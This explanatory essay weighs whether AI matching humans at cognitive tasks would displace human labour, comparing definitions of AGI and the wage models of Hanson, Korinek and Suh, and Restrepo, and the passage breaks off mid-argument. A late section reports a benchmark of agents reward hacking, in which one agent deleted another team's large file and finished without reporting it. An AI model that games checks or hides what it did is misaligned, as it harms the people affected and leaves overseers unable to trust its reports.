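# AI Parity with Humans Across Cognitive Tasks as an Economic Threshold

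## What it means for AI to match people at cognitive work

Cognitive work produces information, such as a program, a report, a drawing or the design of a molecule. AI reaches parity with humans when it does such work at least as well as people do. Researchers mostly call this point artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Earlier machines each took over a few kinds of work and left people the rest. An AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work might leave them much less to move to, so some researchers treat parity as an economic threshold, past which AI could outcompete people for paid work. Others doubt that any such threshold exists.

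People arguing about whether AI matches humans use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions from an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on international security, which used the term for systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning has shifted since the term left the technical literature. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of AGI that "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on a Chinese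 business news site, a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, and he replied that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept.

Task parity means that judges rate AI's output on a given task at least as good as a specified person's. Broad parity means task parity across most kinds of cognitive work.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A staff illustrator at a children's publisher might spend 18 hours of a 40-hour week drawing, 8 on revisions, 6 reading manuscripts and talking to the art director, 4 preparing files for the printer, and 4 on schedules and email. Each of these is a task. Her job is all of these tasks together, and she is answerable for all of them. Her occupation includes everyone with a similar set of tasks, though the sets vary a good deal. A medical illustrator spends hours checking anatomy with surgeons, and a freelancer spends hours finding clients.

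An AI that draws as well as she does has reached task parity on the work that fills 45% of her hours. It is still far from being able to do her whole job, and even further from being able to do the medical illustrator's.

AI researchers give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when the same would be true of every occupation. The combined forecast for occupations was about 70 years later, although an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. The survey team could not explain the gap. It may come from how the questions were framed, or some respondents may have pictured physical work or actual adoption when they read "occupation".

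### Four things to fix

The claim that AI matches humans at cognitive work is incomplete without a set of tasks, a group of humans for comparison, a cost and a level of supervision. Changing any one of these can change whether the claim is true.

Defining parity starts with the tasks, because the rest of the definition depends on them. Drawing a fox in a wood is a different task from drawing the same fox, in the same coat, on 32 pages to fit a text that the author keeps changing.

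The human comparator is the person or group that AI is measured against, such as the average adult, a working professional or the best expert alive. Image models draw much better than the average adult, but publishers hire professionals to illustrate books, so professionals are the more relevant comparator for that work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, faults existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

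AI reaches cost parity on a task when it does the task to the same standard as a person for no more money, including the cost of checking and correcting its work. Suppose a publisher pays a freelancer $400 for a picture. An image model makes one for $2, an art director spends an hour checking it at $60, and one picture in three needs $300 of repair, which adds $100 on average. The AI picture costs $162 on average, less than the freelancer's. If checking takes three hours and every picture needs the repair, it costs $482, more than the freelancer's, even though the model and its price are the same.

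Claims of AI parity are vague about supervision more often than about any other condition. Much of the current debate concerns agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, code or design software. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the word. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process, and users are left unsure when they need to step in. How much supervision an agent needs depends on how much failure its users will tolerate. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

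### The main definitions

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours, wages or number of tasks. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so a literal reading of the definition requires capable robots as well as software.

The survey by Grace and colleagues used the term "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. This definition is far stricter than OpenAI's, because a single remaining task that machines can't do better and more cheaply is enough to keep it from being met.

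*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the human mind instead of the labour market. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its framework scores AI on ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score and is measured with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete.

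The most fully specified definition is the one given to a panel of experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey about the arrival of AGI. The definition sets a percentile, a share of tasks and a price.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparator | Cost | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | No condition | "Highly autonomous" |
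| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, except where being human is the point | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers | "Unaided" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Ten broad mental abilities | A well-educated adult | No condition | No condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile, at 2025 performance | Running cost up to five times that of human labour | No condition |

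No definition in the table gives a testable criterion in every column. The institute's definition comes closest, but it would count an AI that costs five times as much as the professional it outperforms. Such a system would be a scientific landmark, but most employers would have no reason to buy it. At the other extreme, some definitions rely on money alone. METR lists thresholds of $100 billion in profits and of 10% growth in world output. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product can pass the profit test, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

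### Six fields as test cases

Programming, illustration, video production, writing, chemistry and biology are useful test cases because a large part of the work in each ends in a file. Programmers, illustrators, video producers and writers deliver code, images, clips and text. Much of what chemists and biologists produce is also a file, such as an analysis, a protocol, or a proposed molecule or protein sequence. A client can receive these files in the same way from a person or a machine, so direct substitution is possible, unlike in plumbing.

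Fields differ in how people judge whether the file an AI produces is good. Programmers can write tests that a computer runs in seconds, although passing them does not guarantee that a colleague could maintain the code next year. No such test exists for a picture, a film or an essay, so researchers often use blind comparisons, in which graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They report a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. In chemistry and biology, the file is often only a proposal, and testing it requires making the molecule or growing the cells, which takes days or months however quickly the AI produced the proposal.

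These differences directly affect cost parity. Automatic tests make supervision cheap in programming. Illustration still requires paying for an art director's time, and laboratory science for bench space, reagents and the time spent waiting for results.

### What "outcompete" can mean

People who agree that AI will "outcompete" humans may mean three different things. The mildest is that AI does a particular task to the same standard for less money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how this advantage could widen, because human-level agents could work around the clock, run as many copies in parallel, and process information much faster than people. Even so, outcompeting in this sense means only that the market price of the task falls. If an illustration of a fox in a wood sells for less, the illustrator may or may not find better-paid work for the 18 hours it would have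 taken.

A larger claim is that firms run by AI would take customers from firms that employ people. To do so, AI would need more than skill at separate tasks, because a firm has to decide what to make, keep its promises and notice when something is going wrong. 虎嗅网 reports on a shop in San Francisco under AI management that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop proves little, and human founders lose money too. Huang readily declares AGI, but he also distinguishes between doing tasks well and coordinating them. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his example of AGI is an agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

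In its most serious sense, parity means that pay falls below what people can live on. For that to happen, AI would have to lower the value of human work in general, including the work people would switch to. This could happen even without AI-run firms, if human managers bought AI instead of hiring people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a step towards this outcome in 2022, when he wrote that as machines become closer substitutes for labour, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology (quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure*, 2022). He expected people to remain able to insist on a share of the gains if AI augments them. METR calls the effect of AGI on wages contested, and a fall in the price of one task does not settle the question.

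### Whether people are the right yardstick

Some researchers reject the comparison with humans. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that humans are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, because evolution fitted them to the tasks that mattered for survival and they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, but writing a program that beats him is not particularly hard, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess by any standard but their own. They consider a definition of general intelligence modelled on humans inconsistent, and one that demands competence at everything unattainable with finite resources. They would rather measure how fast a system learns new and useful skills, including skills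 that no human has.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of any of these. They seem right about that, but their argument is about the word "general" and the goals of research, and it matters less for jobs. Employers pay for the small, highly structured set of tasks that people find useful, and an AI could do those tasks while failing at most conceivable problems. If specialised systems do beat all-rounders, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, broad parity could come from a collection of them rather than from one AI.

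"Human level" also does not refer to a fixed standard. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that people differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* raises the same problem and proposes three grades: human-competitive AI performs at an average human level, expert-competitive AI does most tasks as an expert would, and full AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level, which no single person can. EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* summarises, in Czech, a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature* arguing that even Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would fail a test of expertise in every field, and that by a fairer test AGI is already here.

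Majumdar also states the point mathematically. A claim of generality holds only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them (how often each comes up), a measure of performance and a budget. Suppose the standard is success on 95% of tasks, and an AI meets it on this year's mix of work. If 6% of the work then shifts to something the AI always fails at, its success rate can be at most 94%, and the claim becomes false although the AI has not changed. Majumdar's conclusion that "arbitrarily small" shifts can overturn a verdict is too strong, because an AI that never fails on the present mix would fall below the standard only if the shift exceeded the failure rate the standard allows, here 5%. The problem still matters in practice, because the mix of tasks in real jobs quite often changes by more than that.

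When the result depends on the mix of tasks, whoever picks them has a good deal of control over it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tests the popular claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. Although "well-educated adult" sounds like a single standard, on evidence from 2024 and 2025 the claim can pass if the claimant chooses the tasks, and it fails if AI has to match the adult's full range of abilities. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition and who stands to gain from the result, which is a fair question about a charter written by a company that sells AI. The paper finds that this charter leaves occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time unspecified. The scoring is one author's judgement, and nobody else has replicated it yet.

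A practical reply to all of this is that an employer does not need a definition of humanity. The children's publisher knows which pictures it wants, which illustrator it would otherwise hire, what she charges and how many hours its art director can spare, so all four conditions are fixed before the comparison starts. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed judging human-level AI by "the tasks for which humans get paid", a line that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. Aguilera Briones concedes that this defence has force, since demanding more generality from a system that already does expert-level paid work can look like metaphysics.

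The reply addresses one hiring decision at a time. Combining thousands of such decisions into a claim about the economy again requires deciding which tasks to count and how heavily to weight them. The comparison also changes because the illustrator can use the image model too. The publisher's real alternative is an illustrator with AI, who may be both faster and cheaper than before. Buyers can also choose AI before it reaches parity. Aguilera Briones notes that AI can displace a worker for reasons of cost and scale alone, and a publisher on a tight budget might well take a slightly worse fox illustration at $162 over a better one at $400.

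## The view that broad parity would let AI replace most human labour

An illustrator who loses a commission to AI could still move into art direction, teach drawing, or write the books she used to illustrate. Workers have mostly adjusted to new machines in this way for about two centuries, and employers have kept hiring them. People who expect AI to replace most human labour think broad parity would remove this option, because AI would also match the illustrator at whatever she tried next.

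80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from a careers advice organisation, contrasts broadly capable AI with cash machines. Banks that installed cash machines kept their tellers, because the tellers could move to other tasks. A machine that also ran the bank's IT, contributed to its strategy and advised its customers, at a lower cost than the staff, would leave the bank with little reason to employ anyone. The tellers couldn't find work at a newspaper or a laboratory either if the same system could do those jobs. A bank has to find and train each new teller, but anyone with enough chips can run another copy of an AI. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that a company with an AI engineer could run between thousands and hundreds of millions of copies of it.

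The usual objection is that new technology also creates new occupations. The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, answer that new occupations mostly recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, decides what output she wants, writes a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all these things before AI models existed. An AI that could do all the old tasks could therefore do a new job as soon as the job existed.

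### Pay that rises before it falls

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson turned this argument into a formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He began with a comparison popular among computer scientists. Technology first made horses more useful, by giving them carriages to pull, and then replaced them with cars, and it could do the same to people.

Hanson models an economy with many kinds of job, ranked by how large an advantage people have over computers. Doing one job well makes the others more valuable, as a good editor is worth more to a publisher with good authors, so when a computer takes over one job, people in the remaining jobs gain. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs and pay rises with the economy. As they get cheaper, they take over jobs in which people's advantage is larger. Once they can do nearly every job, no employer will pay a person much more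 than a computer costs for the same work, so pay falls along with the price of computers. Hanson thinks it could fall below what people need to live on.

He allows two exceptions. People's advantage over machines might grow without limit in the hardest jobs, or the owners of capital might insist on human service, perhaps for status. Otherwise the change could be quick. In one of his examples, people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, the price of computers halves every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years.

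Korinek and Suh work out when the fall in pay would begin. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them, and at any given time machines can do every task below some level of difficulty. Capital, which includes computers and robots, does most of those tasks, and people do the rest. People stay scarce and well paid as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below

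(K/L) / (1 + K/L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the limit is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Beyond it, the tasks that only people can do no longer provide enough work for everyone. Some people have to take work that machines can also do, at the pay a machine would earn, and because workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's pay drops to that level.

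In one of their examples with this ratio of capital to labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. So in this model, wages would collapse well before AI met the every-task definition in Grace and colleagues' survey.

Saving and investment have the opposite effect, because new capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment and simulate four versions of it.

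| Scenario | What machines become able to do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rises roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grows slightly, then collapses before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
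| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of hard ones left over | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

Even the business-as-usual scenario turns bad for workers if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral. When Korinek and Suh assume that this resource receives 10% of all income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even though there are always some tasks that machines can't do.

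### Restrepo's model

Korinek and Suh concentrate on the transition, while Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies where the economy would settle. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that with enough computing power, or compute, AI can do every kind of work people do, including physical work by controlling machinery. He also assumes that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

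He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if it must either expand or become infinitely valuable for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work as examples, and says academic economics may belong there too.

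AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If only people produced energy and AI did everything else, energy output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of chips. Each extra unit of energy would become more valuable, until it would be worth diverting compute to energy production, however much compute that took. The same holds for every other bottleneck. Comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is worse at everything still gains by doing what it is least bad at, doesn't prevent AI from taking over this work, because the AI side of the economy becomes so large that it has to produce all the essentials itself.

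A person can still do bottleneck work alongside AI. An hour of her work saves the compute that AI would have used, and that saving is what the hour is worth to an employer. So

hourly pay = price of compute × compute needed to reproduce an hour of the work.

Someone who can do several tasks will choose the one that would take AI the most compute, because doing that task saves the most. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than it would cost to have AI do that work, because employers would otherwise use AI.

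The ceiling depends on the price of compute. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip (GPU), rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI needs 2 hours on one H100 to reproduce an hour of the illustrator's drawing, and 20 hours to reproduce an hour of working through story changes with an author. Drawing would then pay at most $4.70 an hour and the story work $47, so she would stop drawing for pay. If better software cut the 20 hours to 5, her ceiling would fall to $11.75 an hour.

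Scarce compute protects her, because at the October 2025 rent of $1.70, which SemiAnalysis also reports, her ceiling would have been only $34. Rents have kept climbing since then. Later in 2026 the H100 cost 35% more to rent than in January and the newer H200 cost 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists another Nvidia chip at $3.00 an hour. Hanson's argument that pay would fall relied on computers getting steadily cheaper, but in 2026 the rent on a given chip has gone up. This doesn't refute him, because a shortage can end and each new generation of chips does more work per hour. But anyone who expects pay to collapse soon also has to expect compute to become plentiful soon.

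### A falling share and a falling wage

When the ceiling applies to everyone, total output is proportional to the machines' compute plus the compute needed to reproduce people's work. Suppose reproducing all human work would take 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 of output. With another 100 units in machines, output is $200, and people earn $100, or half. With 9,900 units in machines, output is $10,000. People still earn $100 and nobody's pay has fallen, but labour's share of income is now only 1%. If each unit of compute had also become twice as productive, pay would have doubled.

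The share has a long way to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together now perform about 10²¹. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion brains together perform about 80,000 times as many operations per second as all the computers. The share tends to zero in the model because compute keeps growing, and he cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

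Restrepo also argues that total pay can't end up lower than it was before AGI, because a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. Employers elsewhere would have to pay them at least that much. Wages do collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but most of the difference comes from the starting point. Restrepo's economy before AGI has workers and no compute. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can already do 61% of tasks at the start, and the capital doing those tasks makes workers more productive and better paid. Their starting values imply that pay after the collapse is about 36% of its initial level, which is also what people would earn if machines did nothing.

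Restrepo's guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds. Workers who left today for a zone without AGI would need more than their skills. They would also need buildings, tools and electricity, and would have to bid for them against firms that use AI. He accepts that the argument fails when production depends on other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. A steady wage might also buy less. Korinek warns in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that labour may get cheaper relative to energy, food and housing.

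The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group. A worker earns a premium while she has a skill that the economy needs and AI lacks, and she loses it when AI masters the last such skill she has. If compute limits automation, Restrepo finds that total pay rises steadily, though some workers' pay dips temporarily. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, AI takes over tasks as soon as it can do them, and some workers' pay drops suddenly.

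### Physical work and other doubts about the premises

Restrepo's conclusions depend on his assumption that AI can do physical work too. An AI could reach broad parity and still be unable to change a dressing or fix a pipe. Things that people find easy, such as picking up a cup, often take machines far more computing than things people find hard, such as arithmetic. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's equations.

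In a numerical example, Bara assumes that cognitive and physical work are equally important to output and that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute to reproduce as an hour of cognitive work. With compute growing by about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, labour keeps half of all income. Pay rises because output is growing, but an illustrator, for example, has to retrain for physical work to earn it.

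The dates are not very reliable. Bara calls his inputs rough estimates, and he compares the whole world's compute with a workforce of only about 500,000 full-time workers. Each tenfold increase in that workforce delays both dates by 11.5 years. The gap between the dates is more reliable, because it depends only on the difference in cost and on how fast compute grows. It is about 81 years at Bara's growth rate, but about 23 if compute doubles every year. Labour keeps a share permanently only if some essential physical task is impossible for machines at any cost, or if compute stops growing.

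People who hold the replacement view expect AI to speed up the development of robots that can do physical work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) assumes that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon after AGI, which would help to design them. If that assumption is wrong, AI could match people at all cognitive work and still leave them a great deal of paid work for decades.

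Checking AI's work might also remain a human job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo, arguing that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification. It predicts that firms that deploy AI agents faster than people can check them will produce work that only looks valuable, eroding the economy's capital. People would therefore keep essential roles in setting goals, verifying results and accepting liability. If a $60-an-hour art director had to spend an hour checking each hour's worth of AI story work, the illustrator's ceiling would rise from $47 to $107. Restrepo could reply that checking is a task like any other and that his premise already includes it. The dispute would then be over whether AI will become reliable enough to check AI, which he assumes and doesn't try to show.

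Some people will also prefer a human, whatever machines can do. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Restrepo is more sceptical. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew the patient perfectly, and he assumes that extra compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. That seems plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less plausible for the work of a priest.

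### Bargaining power

In Restrepo's closing example, if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would then lose much more than income. Strikes work because employers need workers. Governments depend on taxes from citizens' work, which gives them reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, so what people want largely determines what firms make. Kulveit and colleagues think these sources of influence would weaken as AI replaced people, even if no AI tried to seize power.

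Competition would drive the process, because firms that kept close human oversight would lose out to firms that handed decisions to AI. The winners could spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters could try to interrupt that progress while politicians still depended on them.

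The main reply is that people would still own capital. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes therefore predict that power would end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. They estimate that everyone losing power while AI does what its owners intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that acts against its owners' intentions.

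This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, since it is hard to see why a few very powerful people with reliable AI advisers would let that happen. It is much less reassuring to someone who lives on her wages, because according to the notes only a small fraction of people would own capital. She would depend on the tax, and a government that no longer needed her work would have to choose to keep paying her.

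## The view that matching people on tasks would not displace them

The forecast that people will end up living on taxes and dividends assumes that employers will buy AI once it can do the work. Many economists doubt this, pointing to the full cost of automation, the cost of checking the AI's work, the scarcity of computing power, and customers who prefer to deal with a person. Each of these reasons could hold even if the others failed.

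### The full cost of automating a task

Firms leave many tasks to people that machines could do, because automating them would lose money. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is for computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Earlier studies of "AI exposure" had estimated which tasks AI might be able to do. Svanberg and colleagues estimated whether automating a task would save a firm money after it paid to build, deploy and maintain the system. Of about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 American occupations, those worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages firms paid for such tasks. The figure reflects what custom-built systems cost at the time, so it is out of date, but the cost of automating a task still matters.

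In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson and Saccocio (2026) attribute the low figure to fixed costs. Building a vision system costs about the same whether it replaces one hour of labour a day or a hundred full-time jobs. Their example is a system that checks ingredients for spoilage, which might save money at a factory baking 70 million loaves a year but not at a corner bakery.

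Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system costs $200,000 to build and $20,000 a year to run, and lasts five years, for an average of $60,000 a year. At the factory, it replaces four inspectors who each earn $45,000, saving $120,000 a year. At the bakery, it would replace half an hour of a baker's day, worth $3,750 a year at $25 an hour. The baker therefore keeps the task, even though the AI is equally good in both places.

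Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, which summarises the same research, predicts that automation will come in two phases. Firms would first automate tasks where automation is already profitable, causing significant disruption. The pace would then slow, because automating the remaining tasks requires much cheaper AI or new business models. For example, a supplier could rent one spoilage system to 100 bakeries. Each bakery's share would be $600 a year, excluding installation, and the baker would then lose the task.

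General-purpose models work like that supplier on a far larger scale. The developer pays the fixed cost once and sells access by the token, a small chunk of text or image data, so a customer can start with almost no upfront spending. The bakery could photograph its ingredients with a phone. If the model cost $60 a year and a baker spent ten minutes a day taking photos and checking whatever the model flagged, the total, including the baker's time, would be about $1,300 a year, roughly a third of what the bakery pays now.

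Most of that $1,300 is the baker's time, and Thompson thinks the cost argument still applies there. Even if a model's work is usable without edits two times out of three, a firm has to find the bad third and pay someone to fix it. Going from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step. Thompson also expects AI to raise or lower pay depending on which part of a job it takes over. Phone navigation reduced the expertise taxi driving required, and drivers' wages fell. When software took over the routine part of proofreading, the remaining work required more expertise, and proofreaders' wages rose.

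People who expect AI to replace workers can accept nearly all of this. In Hanson's model, too, computers take over a job only when they can do it more cheaply. The cost argument therefore concerns when and in what order firms automate, and gives no reason for them to stop. It does mean that showing AI can do a task is very weak evidence that someone is about to lose that task.

### Checking the work

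The baker's ten minutes might be the part that never gets cheap. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu compare two costs for every task in the economy. The cost of doing the task with AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

cost of checking = checker's pay × time until the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience.

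The time it takes to find out whether a task was done well ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. This delay counts as a cost even if nobody spends it examining the investment, because whoever approved the investment is liable in the meantime. Experts can often tell sooner how something will turn out, but they are also expensive. A checker with twice the experience and three times the pay costs 50% more per task. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this tendency "verification cost disease".

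Each task falls into one of four groups, depending on whether AI does it for less than a worker's wage and whether the firm can afford to check the AI's work.

| Regime | Doing it with AI | Checking it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Cheap | Affordable | A short program with automatic tests |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Cheap | Unaffordable | An AI-run fund whose steady returns hide a rare, ruinous loss |
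| Human Artisan Zone | Expensive | Affordable | Mending a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | Expensive | Unaffordable | Bringing on a young researcher over a decade |

In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate rises in proportion to computing power until it reaches 100%. If the share is 30% today, two doublings of computing power bring it to 100%. The share that people can afford to check doesn't change with computing power. If it stays at 40%, then 60% of all tasks end up in the Runaway Risk Zone.

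Catalini, Hui and Wu think the checkable share could shrink. People mostly gain experience by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also stops training its future checkers. The remaining senior staff keep recording their judgements, which helps train AI to replace them. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can read quickly, simulated practice for juniors, and AI that falls back on cautious behaviour when nobody is monitoring it.

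How much checking an agent needs varies greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating, or reward hacking, means fooling the check instead of doing the job, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, told to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

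The score is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

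Suppose a firm orders 100 pieces of work that people would do for $100 each, and that these rates apply to it. Each check takes 15 minutes and, at $60 an hour, costs $15. With the most honest model, the firm might check one piece in ten, for $150, and on average fewer than one bad piece would go undetected. With the least honest model, it would have to check everything, for $1,500, and pay people to redo about 63 pieces, for $6,300. People who used to earn $10,000 from this work would earn $150 in the first case and about $7,800 in the second.

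The example is only rough. The rates come from scenarios in which cheating was an option, and an agent that never cheats can still make honest mistakes. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work.

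Cheating rates also seem to be falling. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. If that continues, one reply to the checking argument is that AI will need less checking and will do more of it itself. Catalini, Hui and Wu answer that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. If an agent gets 5% of its work wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of the errors, 0.5% of the work goes out wrong. If the checker shares most of the agent's blind spots and misses 80% of the errors, 4% goes out wrong, though the firm may believe the figure is 0.5%.

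That is a real problem, but human checking is irreplaceable in the model partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes or fails a test, it counts as ordinary work that AI can do. Only the remaining checking is left to people, and the equations don't determine how much will remain.

The paper's own analysis is an even bigger problem for this view. Firms in the Runaway Risk Zone deploy the AI unchecked instead of hiring more checkers, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the eventual damage. Workers lose those tasks anyway, and the work is done worse. Checking protects jobs only if courts, insurers or regulators make the firm pay for its AI's mistakes, which is why Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend strict liability rules.

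### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people might keep paid work even if AI were cheap, reliable and better than them at everything. His argument relies on the principle of comparative advantage. Computing power is limited, and a chip doing one task can't do another at the same time, so it makes sense to use chips where their advantage over people is greatest and leave the other tasks to people.

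Take an economy with only two products, reports and drawings, in which AI is better at both.

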